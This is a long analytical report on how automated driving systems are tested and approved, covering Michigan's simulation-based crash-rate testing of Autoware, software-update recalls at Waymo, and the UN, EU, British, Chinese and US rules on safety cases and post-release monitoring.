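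### The Driving Intelligence Test

The Michigan team uses this method in the Driving Intelligence Test, the companion to its Behavioral Competency Test. The tested vehicle drives laps among other vehicles that interact with it in a simulated Mcity, which has six signalled junctions and three roundabouts. A lap ends when the vehicle finishes or crashes.

Liu and colleagues first had to make the simulated drivers crash as often as real ones. Models built from recorded driving learn mostly from journeys without a crash, so the researchers added human error. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small probability of briefly failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers then repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. Without an automated vehicle, the finished simulation had 2.93 crashes per million miles,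 compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021.

This close match is less impressive because the researchers had tuned the simulation to crash statistics. It shows that the simulated crashes are about as frequent as real ones and of similar types, but not that they unfold the same way. Michigan's records may also undercount crashes. Kalra and Paddock give an estimate that about twice as many crashes happen in America as are reported, and if Michigan's records have a similar gap, the simulated drivers crash too rarely.

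Autoware, which had failed eight of the fourteen competences, then drove about 3,500 laps. Its estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. No plausible error in the benchmark could explain a difference that large. However, a few thousand miles of ordinary simulation would also have revealed the weakness of a vehicle that crashes about every 330 miles. The method is most valuable for vehicles that are close to or better than human drivers, but the evidence for those vehicles comes from the simplified driving models of 2021, not from a complete ADS.

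Liu and colleagues also describe three faults that the laps brought to light:

- At a small roundabout, another vehicle edged slightly into Autoware's path. Autoware planned a new route around it, hit a software error and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The team reported the fault and Autoware's developers fixed it.
- When Autoware had priority, it did not slow for aggressive drivers joining from a side road until they were already in its path, which led to several crashes.
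- Autoware made its needless stop at a green light, caused by its prediction module.

The roundabout error is the best argument for testing whole journeys, since a tester would have written that exact case only by luck. The other two are less novel, because the competency test had already exposed collisions with merging vehicles and Autoware's developers already knew about the prediction problem.

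The team repeated the exercise with Autoware driving a real Lincoln MKZ on the Mcity track. The surrounding vehicles existed only in software, which sent their positions to the car. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still "collided" with it. The exercise confirmed that the test works with a real car's brakes and steering, but it used the same simulated traffic as before.

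### What a simulated crash rate takes for granted

A crash rate from simulation applies to real roads only as far as the simulation resembles them. Researchers call the difference the reality gap. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to the physical vehicle. A simulation can also miss failures that would occur on the road, and this is the more dangerous error if the result is used to justify release.

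The hardest part of a simulation to check is whether its road users are realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how simulated road users behave and move, and in how often different situations occur, and proposes using real crash records to guide the simulation. Importance sampling makes such errors matter more. Every weight includes the model's estimate of how likely a dangerous manoeuvre is in real traffic, so if the model has drivers running red lights twice as often as they really do, the estimated rate of such collisions doubles.

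The Michigan results also leave out the sensors, so the 3.01 figure describes only Autoware's decisions and control, and the complete system would probably do worse. Tests can't leave out the sensors when a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Testing those systems requires realistic artificial sensor data, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding existing sensor simulation software. They regard the gap between simulation and reality as one of the method's most significant challenges.

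Finally, a crash rate applies to only one operational design domain, and roads change even within that domain. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026), Waymo disclosed that its cars might enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed, sometimes because they failed to recognise the zone. A simulation built on a fixed map would not reveal this failure unless someone had added roadworks.

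The strength of the evidence also depends on how often different conditions occur. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a vehicle that has driven safely in a city through the winter and must now be shown to be safe there in summer. In their example, adverse situations make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. On these assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, even though the software and the streets are the same.

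### A standard for simulators

Until recently, regulators had no internationally agreed way to judge the simulators behind the results they received. The International Organization for Standardization published a first document on this, ISO/PAS 34506, on 7 October (ISO, 2026). Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* explains that the scheme assesses how well a simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use it to support an application under the new UN regulation on automated driving, which requires them to show that their test environments are credible.

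The standard covers closed-loop tests, in which the simulated world responds to the vehicle's actions, and open-loop tests, in which it does not. It does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those of a sensor or of a vehicle's movement, or assess the ADS itself. A qualified simulator could therefore still contain a camera model that needs separate validation. The developer Wayve, which contributed to the standard, welcomed it but said it hoped the standard would be extended to the latest simulation methods.

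### After a software update

All the mileage calculations assume that the vehicle stays the same, but developers change their software constantly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that a release dated 20 August 2025 could make a car waiting for a school bus drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, an existing feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles could classify the waiting car as being in the way.

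Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. The company began installing a correction on 5 November, by which time the fault could affect 3,067 vehicles. Nobody was hit, though Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. Driving before August could not have revealed the fault, because it came from a new component acting on an old one. The eleven weeks between the faulty release and the correction were also too short to gather much evidence on deaths, since even 3,000 cars driving without pause would have covered only about half of the 275 million miles.

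*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testing on the same software version that the safety claim is about. It describes reusing results from earlier versions of machine-learning components as probably infeasible, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed inside the components.

Zhao and colleagues allow some evidence from an old version to be reused for a new one, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers.

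| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of just 1 per cent requires 19 million miles of testing. Testing the old version from scratch took only 69 million miles because the assessor began with 90 per cent confidence in its design. For the new version, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. Developers normally expect an update to be an improvement, so they easily become highly confident in it, but the school bus case shows that this confidence needs its own evidence.

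Some evidence remains valid after a software update. Recorded traffic and calibrated simulations describe other road users, so the developer can reuse them to test the new version. Results from the old version can also improve the stand-in model used in importance sampling. Evidence about an unchanged emergency system remains useful if that system, unlike Waymo's feature for priority vehicles, works independently of the software that changed. For the remaining uncertainty, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer releases vehicles in stages and each period of safe driving supports a prediction about the next.

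## What must a manufacturer prove under UN, EU, British and Chinese rules?

Competency tests only sample a vehicle's driving, and crash statistics build up too slowly to show much about its safety before release. Regulators have therefore begun to ask manufacturers for a safety case that combines test results, simulation, engineering analysis and a plan for monitoring the vehicle after release. In countries with type approval, an authority decides whether to accept the case.

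### A safety case for one manoeuvre

A safety case is made of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the vehicle that could be false, such as "it stops at red lights". The evidence consists of test results, calculations and records, and the argument is the reasoning from that evidence to the claim. For an ADS, the main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain. The manufacturer supports this claim with many narrower ones about particular situations, faults and users.

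Suppose a car is driving on a 25 mph street lined with parked vans, where a pedestrian may step out between two of them. The manufacturer claims that the car will not hit the pedestrian unless they step out too late for any careful driver to stop.

| Narrower claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows to 20 mph beside parked vans | With a half-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s², it needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph but only 11 from 20 mph | Brake tests, and logs of its speed on 500 such streets |
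| It starts to brake within half a second of a person appearing | The stopping distances assume this, and half-hidden people are the hardest to recognise | Track tests with adult and child dummies, and recordings from the road |
| It brakes hard enough | The simulator covers more combinations of speed and distance than a track can, and its results match the track's | 2,000 simulated cases, 40 of which testers repeated on the track |

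An assessor can challenge any row. For instance, the dummies may all have appeared in daylight, or the 40 repeated cases may have been the easy ones. Gaps in the argument are harder to spot than gaps in the evidence. A developer could have cited Autoware's clean record at marked crossings to argue that it would also brake for pedestrians elsewhere, and that conclusion would have been false. Assessors therefore have to look for what a safety case omits as well as check what it includes.

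### Adopted in June, but not yet in force

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving, both covering every ADS from Level 3 upwards. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that there are two sets because countries belong to different treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement among countries that use type approval, including Japan, South Korea and the EU's members. Regulations under this agreement bind the countries that apply them, and an approval granted in one of these countries is valid in the others. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. It is a shared technical standard that has no legal force in a country until that country writes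 it into its own rules. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start that process but can decline to adopt the rules if it explains why in writing.

In December 2026, No. 185 is still a draft in law despite the June vote, so no manufacturer can hold an approval under it. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) explained that the regulation will count as adopted, and take effect the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months. Objections seem unlikely to block it, since the European Commission, Japan and the UK all sponsored its sister regulation. A country can also accept the regulation but give notice that it does not intend to apply it yet.

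A long guidance document on how to interpret the rules will be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so authorities may have to start work with only a draft. The UN working group also expects at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

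### What the UN rules ask for

In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted the UN rules, told WP.29 that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts this "safety assurance" approach with explicit performance metrics. The UN rules therefore have no equivalent of the Michigan test's 36 cut-ins, with a set score that every vehicle must reach.

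The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning the company's own rules and routines for finding and dealing with risks. UN News (2026) reports that this must cover the ADS's whole life cycle and that auditors will examine it. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs describes audit checks that do not require anyone to watch the vehicle drive. The authority would check that the company has a written safety policy with a clear structure of responsibility, training plans, suitable qualifications for people whose decisions affect safety, and ways to involve staff in a "culture of safety".

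Next, the manufacturer must support its safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that its test environments are credible. The draft GTR covered credibility in great detail, down to the qualifications of individual people who work on the simulation, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) complained. The Alliance, which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported adoption of the rules but sent the American regulator a long list of objections. It objected, for example, that the draft requires "sufficient" validation without setting a threshold, which leaves the manufacturer with an endless range of things to test.

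Authorities can then run their own tests, called confirmatory tests, which are the closest the UN system comes to a driving examination. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the European Commission's proposed guidance on how an assessor should choose the scenarios. The assessor may start from the claims in the safety case, pick situations inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it, and run them in simulation. In the example of the parked vans, an assessor who doubted the evidence on children could run that part of the test again at dusk. Testing doubtful evidence is a better use of a few days on a track than repeating tests the manufacturer has already passed, but it works only if the assessor can tell which argument is weak. Under the draft GTR, each country may decide whether to run confirmatory tests at all.

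### Monitoring after release

The manufacturer's duties continue after approval. The vehicle must carry a data recorder, and Sandhu and colleagues list the events the manufacturer must report, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, driving outside the operational design domain, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, send a follow-up within 30 days where the rules require one, and submit safety data every year. It must also be able to switch the ADS off remotely and keep it off until somebody restores permission.

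Reporting thresholds are still in dispute. An injury counted under the draft GTR if it needed "medical attention", which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation said could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Damage counted if the vehicle had to be towed, although a light knock to a sensor can immobilise an automated car. According to GlobalAutoRegs summaries of the working group's October papers, the UK thinks the definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, and the European Commission wants objective limits based on how abruptly the vehicle's speed changes in a crash.

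Crashes are also a slow way to learn about a vehicle, so the Commission is interested in warning signs that occur more often, such as near misses. It tested several measures on recordings of ordinary drivers that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883. This means that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is a good result for recognising a dangerous moment, but recordings of human drivers can't show whether a fleet of automated vehicles with fewer such moments will also have fewer crashes.

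The rules are weakest on what happens when monitoring finds a problem. The Commission has proposed explicit steps for correcting the problem and then reviewing the approval, and a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Waymo's school bus fault was a failure of this kind.

### Who is the competent and careful driver?

The UN rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because average crash rates include the crashes of people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

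Suppose that careful drivers cover 90 per cent of all miles and crash once per million miles, and that impaired or distracted drivers cover the other 10 per cent and crash ten times as often. The average rate is then:

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.9 crashes per million miles

An automated vehicle with 1.5 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one. By the 3/*r* rule, a manufacturer would need about 1.6 million crash-free miles to show that its vehicle beats the average driver's rate, and 3 million to show that it beats the careful driver's.

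These figures are invented because official statistics don't include a crash rate for competent and careful drivers. To estimate one, a researcher has to decide which drivers to exclude. Excluding drunk drivers is easy to justify, but it is less clear whether to exclude people who were slightly over the speed limit, or a normally careful driver who glanced away for two seconds.

The phrase can also describe conduct in a particular situation. British courts have long used it this way, because driving is careless in law when it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The courts therefore consider what such a driver would have done when, for example, a pedestrian appeared, regardless of how often drivers crash overall.

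Engineers can turn this into a number by defining a reference driver. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its motorway lane, defines one for when another vehicle cuts in. This imaginary driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. By these figures, a driver closing on the other car at 10 m/s needs about 21 metres to avoid a collision. An ADS that has that distance and still hits the other car has driven worse than the reference driver. But somebody must define such a driver for every type of encounter, and a reaction time doesn't capture a good driver's anticipation.

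Proposed UN guidance would let manufacturers choose between these approaches. Under a British proposal of May 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), each manufacturer would be asked to explain how it determines and applies the benchmark, taking account of national differences. A later version, recorded under the same title, adds that no single approach should be presumed better and that a manufacturer may combine several. The stated reason is that the benchmark is a general, technology-neutral concept, and the right way to apply it depends on how each safety case is built. A slow shuttle on a fixed route does face different risks from a motorway system, and for many situations there is no agreed reference driver.

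This freedom means that two approved vehicles may have met different standards, and a manufacturer can pick the one that makes its system look best. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the benchmark has no objective measure, and would prefer to rely for now on the "absence of unreasonable risk", but that is no easier to measure. The Alliance has a stronger point about another provision in the draft, that the ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions". Read literally, no driver could guarantee that. Much depends on the word "cause", because a car hit from behind at a red light has not caused a collision.

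Regulators also have to decide which road users the careful driver looks out for. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, an organisation taking part in the UN talks, proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the proposal would require a car to respond to insects. The working party postponed the decision.

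### The EU's existing approval

The EU already has its own type approval for fully automated vehicles, which need no driver while the ADS is on, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated valet parking, where a car parks itself in a set facility. Private cars with a motorway lane-keeping ADS come under UN Regulation No. 157 instead.

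The Commission's approach relies heavily on traffic scenarios, which it classes as nominal, critical or failure scenarios. For a shuttle approaching a pedestrian crossing, a nominal scenario might have a person wait at the kerb and then walk across at normal speed. In a critical scenario, low sun might blind the cameras as the person steps out. In a failure scenario, one of the shuttle's sensors might stop working on the approach. The manufacturer documents the scenarios it selected and the results. The approval authority, or a technical service it appoints, assesses the system against the regulation's requirements.

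The EU system combines scenario tests with a safety argument because, according to the regulation, automated driving systems are too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, report data from vehicles in use and sign a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk.

The Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk, for passengers and other road users, than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Unlike the UN's benchmark, this compares the ADS with the driving it would replace, which for a city shuttle may be that of professional bus drivers. In the invented example above, a vehicle with 1.5 crashes per million miles would pass if compared with ordinary traffic but fail if compared with the careful driver. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to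 bring No. 185 into its own system soon, and EU rules would then contain both benchmarks.

Until 2026, the EU also restricted whole-vehicle approval of these vehicles to small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 of a type per year under EU Regulation 2018/858. The limit reduced the harm a mistaken approval could do and gave authorities time to learn from a small fleet, but it also made it hard for manufacturers to recover their development costs. The Commission had planned to write the requirements for unlimited series by July 2024.

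*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU rules in March 2026. It removed the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Draft recitals published by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU legislation, explain that the Commission first needed extra safety requirements and selected test scenarios suited to parking areas and very low speeds. Lifting the limit there first was sensible, because a car meets fewer kinds of situation in a parking area than in a city, and at walking pace it can nearly always stop.

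Member states keep the right to regulate where fully automated vehicles may drive and how local transport services operate, so an EU approval doesn't entitle a company to run a service. A shuttle approved in one country may still need permission to use a particular street in another.

### Britain's self-driving test

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must prove that its vehicle passes the "self-driving test". The vehicle must have a feature that allows it to travel autonomously, and must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

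A company therefore cannot make up for weak driving by adding someone to catch the errors. Avride's cars in Dallas had an operator ready to take the wheel, so they would not have been travelling autonomously in the British sense, whatever automation level their maker gave them. Moving the operator to an office would not change this, because the definition does not depend on where the person sits. Remote staff who only give guidance when a car is stationary do not seem to prevent it from qualifying as autonomous, since they are not there to step in immediately. There may be disputes about staff who watch several live video feeds and can order a car to stop.

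Under the Act, driving is safe if it is of "an acceptably safe standard", and legal if the risk of a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This is more realistic than requiring vehicles to obey traffic rules without exception, because even a careful driver sometimes has to cross a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry. The Act leaves the minister who authorises the vehicle to decide what is acceptable.

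To guide that decision, the Act requires a statement of safety principles, and the government published ten draft principles in June 2026. Under the Act, the principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better with them than without them. The second aim concerns the whole road network. A vehicle that matched careful drivers would improve safety if it replaced average driving, but it could make the roads more dangerous if it drew passengers off trains or added many new journeys. If a vehicle passes the test, the Act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself.

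### China adds more detail

China helped sponsor GTR No. 26, but because it is a party only to the 1998 agreement, it is free to go further in its own rules. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the corresponding Chinese regulation builds on the draft GTR but has "additional and more detailed provisions", in line with the national regulatory system. She also said that the UN documents needed more work.

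A safety case written for Europe may therefore not be enough in China. With more detailed provisions, a company knows in advance what it must show, an authority can refuse a vehicle without having to win an argument about its safety case, and two approved vehicles are easier to compare. But a detailed rule can only cover hazards that its writers thought of, and developers can train their systems to satisfy it. The UN approach makes the manufacturer responsible for looking for hazards nobody has listed, but gives the authority fewer specific requirements to enforce.

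Chinese standards are also influencing the UN guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, drafters have proposed listing two of them as references, one on functional safety and one on the safety of a system's intended functions.

### Systems built as a single AI model

In the example of the parked vans, recognising a person and braking were separate steps, each with its own evidence. That works for a system with separate modules, but many developers now use end-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task, from interpreting the sensor data to deciding what to do.

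Japan presented a paper on them to the UN working group, dated 3 October 2026 and summarised in GlobalAutoRegs. The paper acknowledges that they can respond flexibly to traffic and are cheaper to introduce in new places because they depend less on detailed maps. It also raises concerns that outsiders have little insight into how the model reaches a decision, that it may be difficult to reproduce what the system did, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash.

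When Autoware stopped needlessly at a green light, the Michigan researchers could trace the error to its prediction module, so a developer would know where to correct it. If Autoware had been a single model, they might have known only that the car sometimes stops at green lights. A developer could retrain that model until the error disappeared from the tests, but would find it harder to explain why the error should not return in a slightly different situation.

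A manufacturer can still write a safety case for such a system, but the case has to rely more on how the whole vehicle behaves and less on how its parts work. That requires more testing and closer monitoring after release. The manufacturer could still use a traditional safety argument for any separate emergency-stop system.

In its paper, Japan suggests identifying the issues, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own, and only then amending the rules. It has not proposed a ban or a special test. Sandhu and colleagues point out that, for now, the UN framework assumes a vehicle's software does not keep learning by itself on the road and change how it drives. Developers can still train a model on data from the whole fleet and install a new version if they treat it as a software update. This way, an authority can at least know which version it is assessing, even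 if nobody can fully explain that version's decisions.

### What does an approval certify?

An approval under No. 185 will mainly certify that an authority has audited the company's processes and accepted its argument. The authority may see the vehicle drive in confirmatory tests, but these can cover only a small part of what the safety case claims. The EU's system gives more weight to driving behaviour through its scenarios. The British test comes closest to certifying the driving itself, because the minister must conclude that the vehicle can travel safely with nobody watching. Much of the evidence will still come from the manufacturer, however.

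One good reason to certify processes is that a driving test covers only one version of the software, and the next may bring new faults, as Waymo's did. An audit can examine how quickly a company's monitoring detects problems, who has the authority to take cars off the road, and whether the company checks how new components interact with old ones.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation answers that regulating processes depends on the judgement of the people involved and does not guarantee a minimum standard of performance. The Alliance has an interest in lighter rules, but the criticism is fair. A company with an excellent training plan and a clear safety policy can still produce a car that brakes too late for pedestrians. The Alliance also doubts that any country has the expertise to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft GTR envisages. Authorities without that expertise may check only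 that the documents are complete, because they can't judge whether the contents are right.

In October 2026 the UK reported that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, while some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The UK and Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency have also explored whether a supplier could get its ADS approved separately from the car. The authority would then not have to reassess the same software for every model. But GlobalAutoRegs lists the problems the two raised, including suppliers that withhold information and uncertainty over who is legally responsible. A separate approval would also provide little evidence of driving competence until somebody had tested the ADS in the car it would drive.

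Authorities could strengthen the weakest part without abandoning the UN approach. Nothing prevents them from using a fixed competency test, such as the Michigan one, as one of their confirmatory tests. If a vehicle failed it, the manufacturer would have to explain the failures before anyone read the rest of the safety case.

Even a sound approval does not cover how people will use the vehicle. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, points out that a car may be technically able to drive without an ordinary driver knowing how to operate it safely. This matters most for Level 3 systems, and in October, Canada and four European bodies and governments, including Norway and Finland, were still proposing changes to the rules on how an ADS hands control back to the driver.

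## What must be shown before release in the United States?

A company can put an automated vehicle into service in the United States without any federal official reading its safety case or watching it drive, as long as the vehicle has the equipment that federal standards require. States may ask for more. NHTSA mostly examines the driving after release, when crashes or complaints suggest that something is wrong.

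### Certifying the equipment

A 1966 law created the federal vehicle safety standards. Each one sets a result the vehicle must achieve, such as a maximum stopping distance, and leaves the manufacturer to decide how to achieve it. The manufacturer certifies compliance using its own tests or calculations, and NHTSA can later test the vehicle or demand the evidence behind the certificate.

The federal standards have historically assumed that a human would be driving, as NHTSA acknowledged in December 2025. They cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors, wipers and airbags, while the states decide who is fit to drive. A 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking comes closest to regulating driving, but it covers only braking for a vehicle or pedestrian ahead.

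In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the federal requirement for a hand or foot brake in vehicles that no human will ever drive. According to a review by the law firm Covington (2026), these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance as any other car. But the agency treats whether the brakes "are actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario" as a separate question about the ADS. A car could therefore pass the federal brake test and still hit pedestrians because its software brakes too late, as Autoware did in simulation.

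Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and told NHTSA that it complies with all applicable standards. The company began commercial service with a small number of the cars in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit will examine Tesla's data and how far the company relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to such a car. NHTSA is rewriting several of those standards, but the existing ones remain in force until it finishes.

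The audit is about equipment. The Cybercab could fail it and still be an excellent driver, or pass it and be a poor one.

### Exemptions for cars without controls

A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet a standard can apply for an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes two kinds, one for research and demonstrations and one for commercial use.

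| Vehicle | What the company needs from NHTSA | Can it charge for rides? |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every standard | Nothing in advance | Yes, if the state allows it |
| Does not meet every standard, used for research or demonstrations | Special exemption | No |
| Does not meet every standard, used commercially | General exemption | Yes, in limited numbers and for a limited time |

Special exemptions are fairly common. From 2016 to 2025, NHTSA issued them for more than 460 imported automated vehicles, and in April 2025 it opened them to vehicles built in the United States. A general exemption is harder to get because the agency must invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest. The company must also meet one of four legal grounds, such as showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

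Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has tried both self-certification and exemption. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), it self-certified a vehicle without human controls in 2022, as Tesla has now done. NHTSA questioned the certification, and after about two years of stalemate Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. It applied in September 2025 for relief from parts of eight standards. The lawyer Fischer reports in *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026) that Zoox received permission on 30 July 2026 to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

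NHTSA now attaches an "operational authorization" to such exemptions when it thinks closer oversight is needed. The authorization sets terms suited to what the ADS can currently do, and NHTSA can change them later. A company might begin with a small, low-speed service and ask to expand as the software improves. NHTSA used to set fixed conditions for a vehicle's whole life, but found this impractical for software that keeps changing.

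These authorizations give the agency some advance control over where and how an automated vehicle operates, but only because the vehicle lacks some piece of conventional equipment. A company that installs the same ADS in an ordinary car with a steering wheel needs no federal authorization, even though its software may drive no better.

### Acting after the event

NHTSA can still act against bad driving when no standard covers it. Federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and the agency can treat poor driving by an ADS as such a defect. It has used this power on driver assistance systems too, as in the recall of Tesla's Autopilot.

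In effect, the driving test takes place after release. Avride's cars had been carrying passengers on streets shared with other road users for about eight months by the time the company filed its recall report.

NHTSA relies heavily on a crash-reporting order, first issued in 2021, to find such problems. Before then, it often learned of crashes from the news, the police or companies that chose to tell it. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 driver assistance system was operating at the time of the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

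NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective 16 June. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one day to file a first report. When a crash involves several companies, they no longer all have to report it, and a company with no crashes in a month no longer has to file a report saying so. The agency also stopped requiring reports of some types of crash that had seldom led to further inquiries, although it says that most crashes that were reportable before still are.

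From June through December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Between June 2025 and July 2026, the agency's contact with companies about reported crashes contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

The changes in 2026 have been administrative. In May, NHTSA asked the White House, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), for approval to keep collecting the streamlined reports for another three years. The agency is also drafting a rule that would make the reporting duty permanent.

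Investigators can use reports made under the order to find patterns, but not to establish how safe a system is, because companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive. Without mileage, the 517 ADS crashes could be a good record or a bad one. They also don't show that an ADS is safer than driver assistance, since the two kinds of system cover different distances on different roads and have different reporting thresholds. In a letter to NHTSA in June, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data, citing a Reuters investigation into Tesla's safety claims for Full Self-Driving.

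Sometimes the agency complains to the whole industry without opening a case. On 8 July 2026 it wrote to developers about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and cones. The agency asked developers to bring solutions to a meeting and reminded them of its enforcement powers. Fischer notes that the letter named no company and set no performance standard.

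### A federal standard for driving?

NHTSA has begun work on a standard for driving competence, a process it announced in March 2026. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg News that he wanted to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (*NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, 2026). The agency plans first to ask the public and the industry which behavioural competencies an automated vehicle needs, and then to develop tests to measure them.

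By law, a federal standard must be practicable and objective, and a manufacturer must be able to work out for itself whether its vehicle passes. A test like the Michigan one, with set encounters and a clear result, suits these requirements. Completely secret test cases, which Peng proposed to guard against training to the test, would be difficult to reconcile with them. A standard could publish the range of speeds and distances and let NHTSA test at any point within it. Developers would know what skill they had to demonstrate, but would gain little by preparing for a few exact cases.

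A safety case fits less easily into this system. Two qualified assessors can disagree about whether the same argument is good enough, and a manufacturer cannot know the answer before it certifies. This also complicates the use of the UN rules. Under the 1998 agreement, the United States is now expected to start adopting GTR No. 26 or explain in writing why it cannot. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the country may adopt all or only parts of the text.

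The law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own rules, partly because American standards have to be more specific. Sidley still expects the text to influence what American regulators regard as good evidence.

In the meantime, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance of 2017. A notice of 31 July 2026, which NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* summarises, invites comments for a year. The agency intends to publish draft chapters one at a time and eventually combine them. Its list of possible chapters, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, has 15 entries, including:

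- system capabilities and behavioural competencies
- the safety case
- remote assistance and operational oversight
- work zones
- considerations for driverless deployment

Several of these correspond to known failures. For example, Waymo's construction-zone recall would fall under work zones, and its remote agent's mistake about a school bus would fall under remote assistance. If the chapters are specific, they could give states and courts a benchmark for what a careful developer does. But the guidance will not be binding, and the comment period alone runs until 31 July 2027.

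In June NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles that the Biden administration had proposed. Covington reports that companies' comments suggested few would take part, and that safety groups doubted a voluntary programme could regulate enough.

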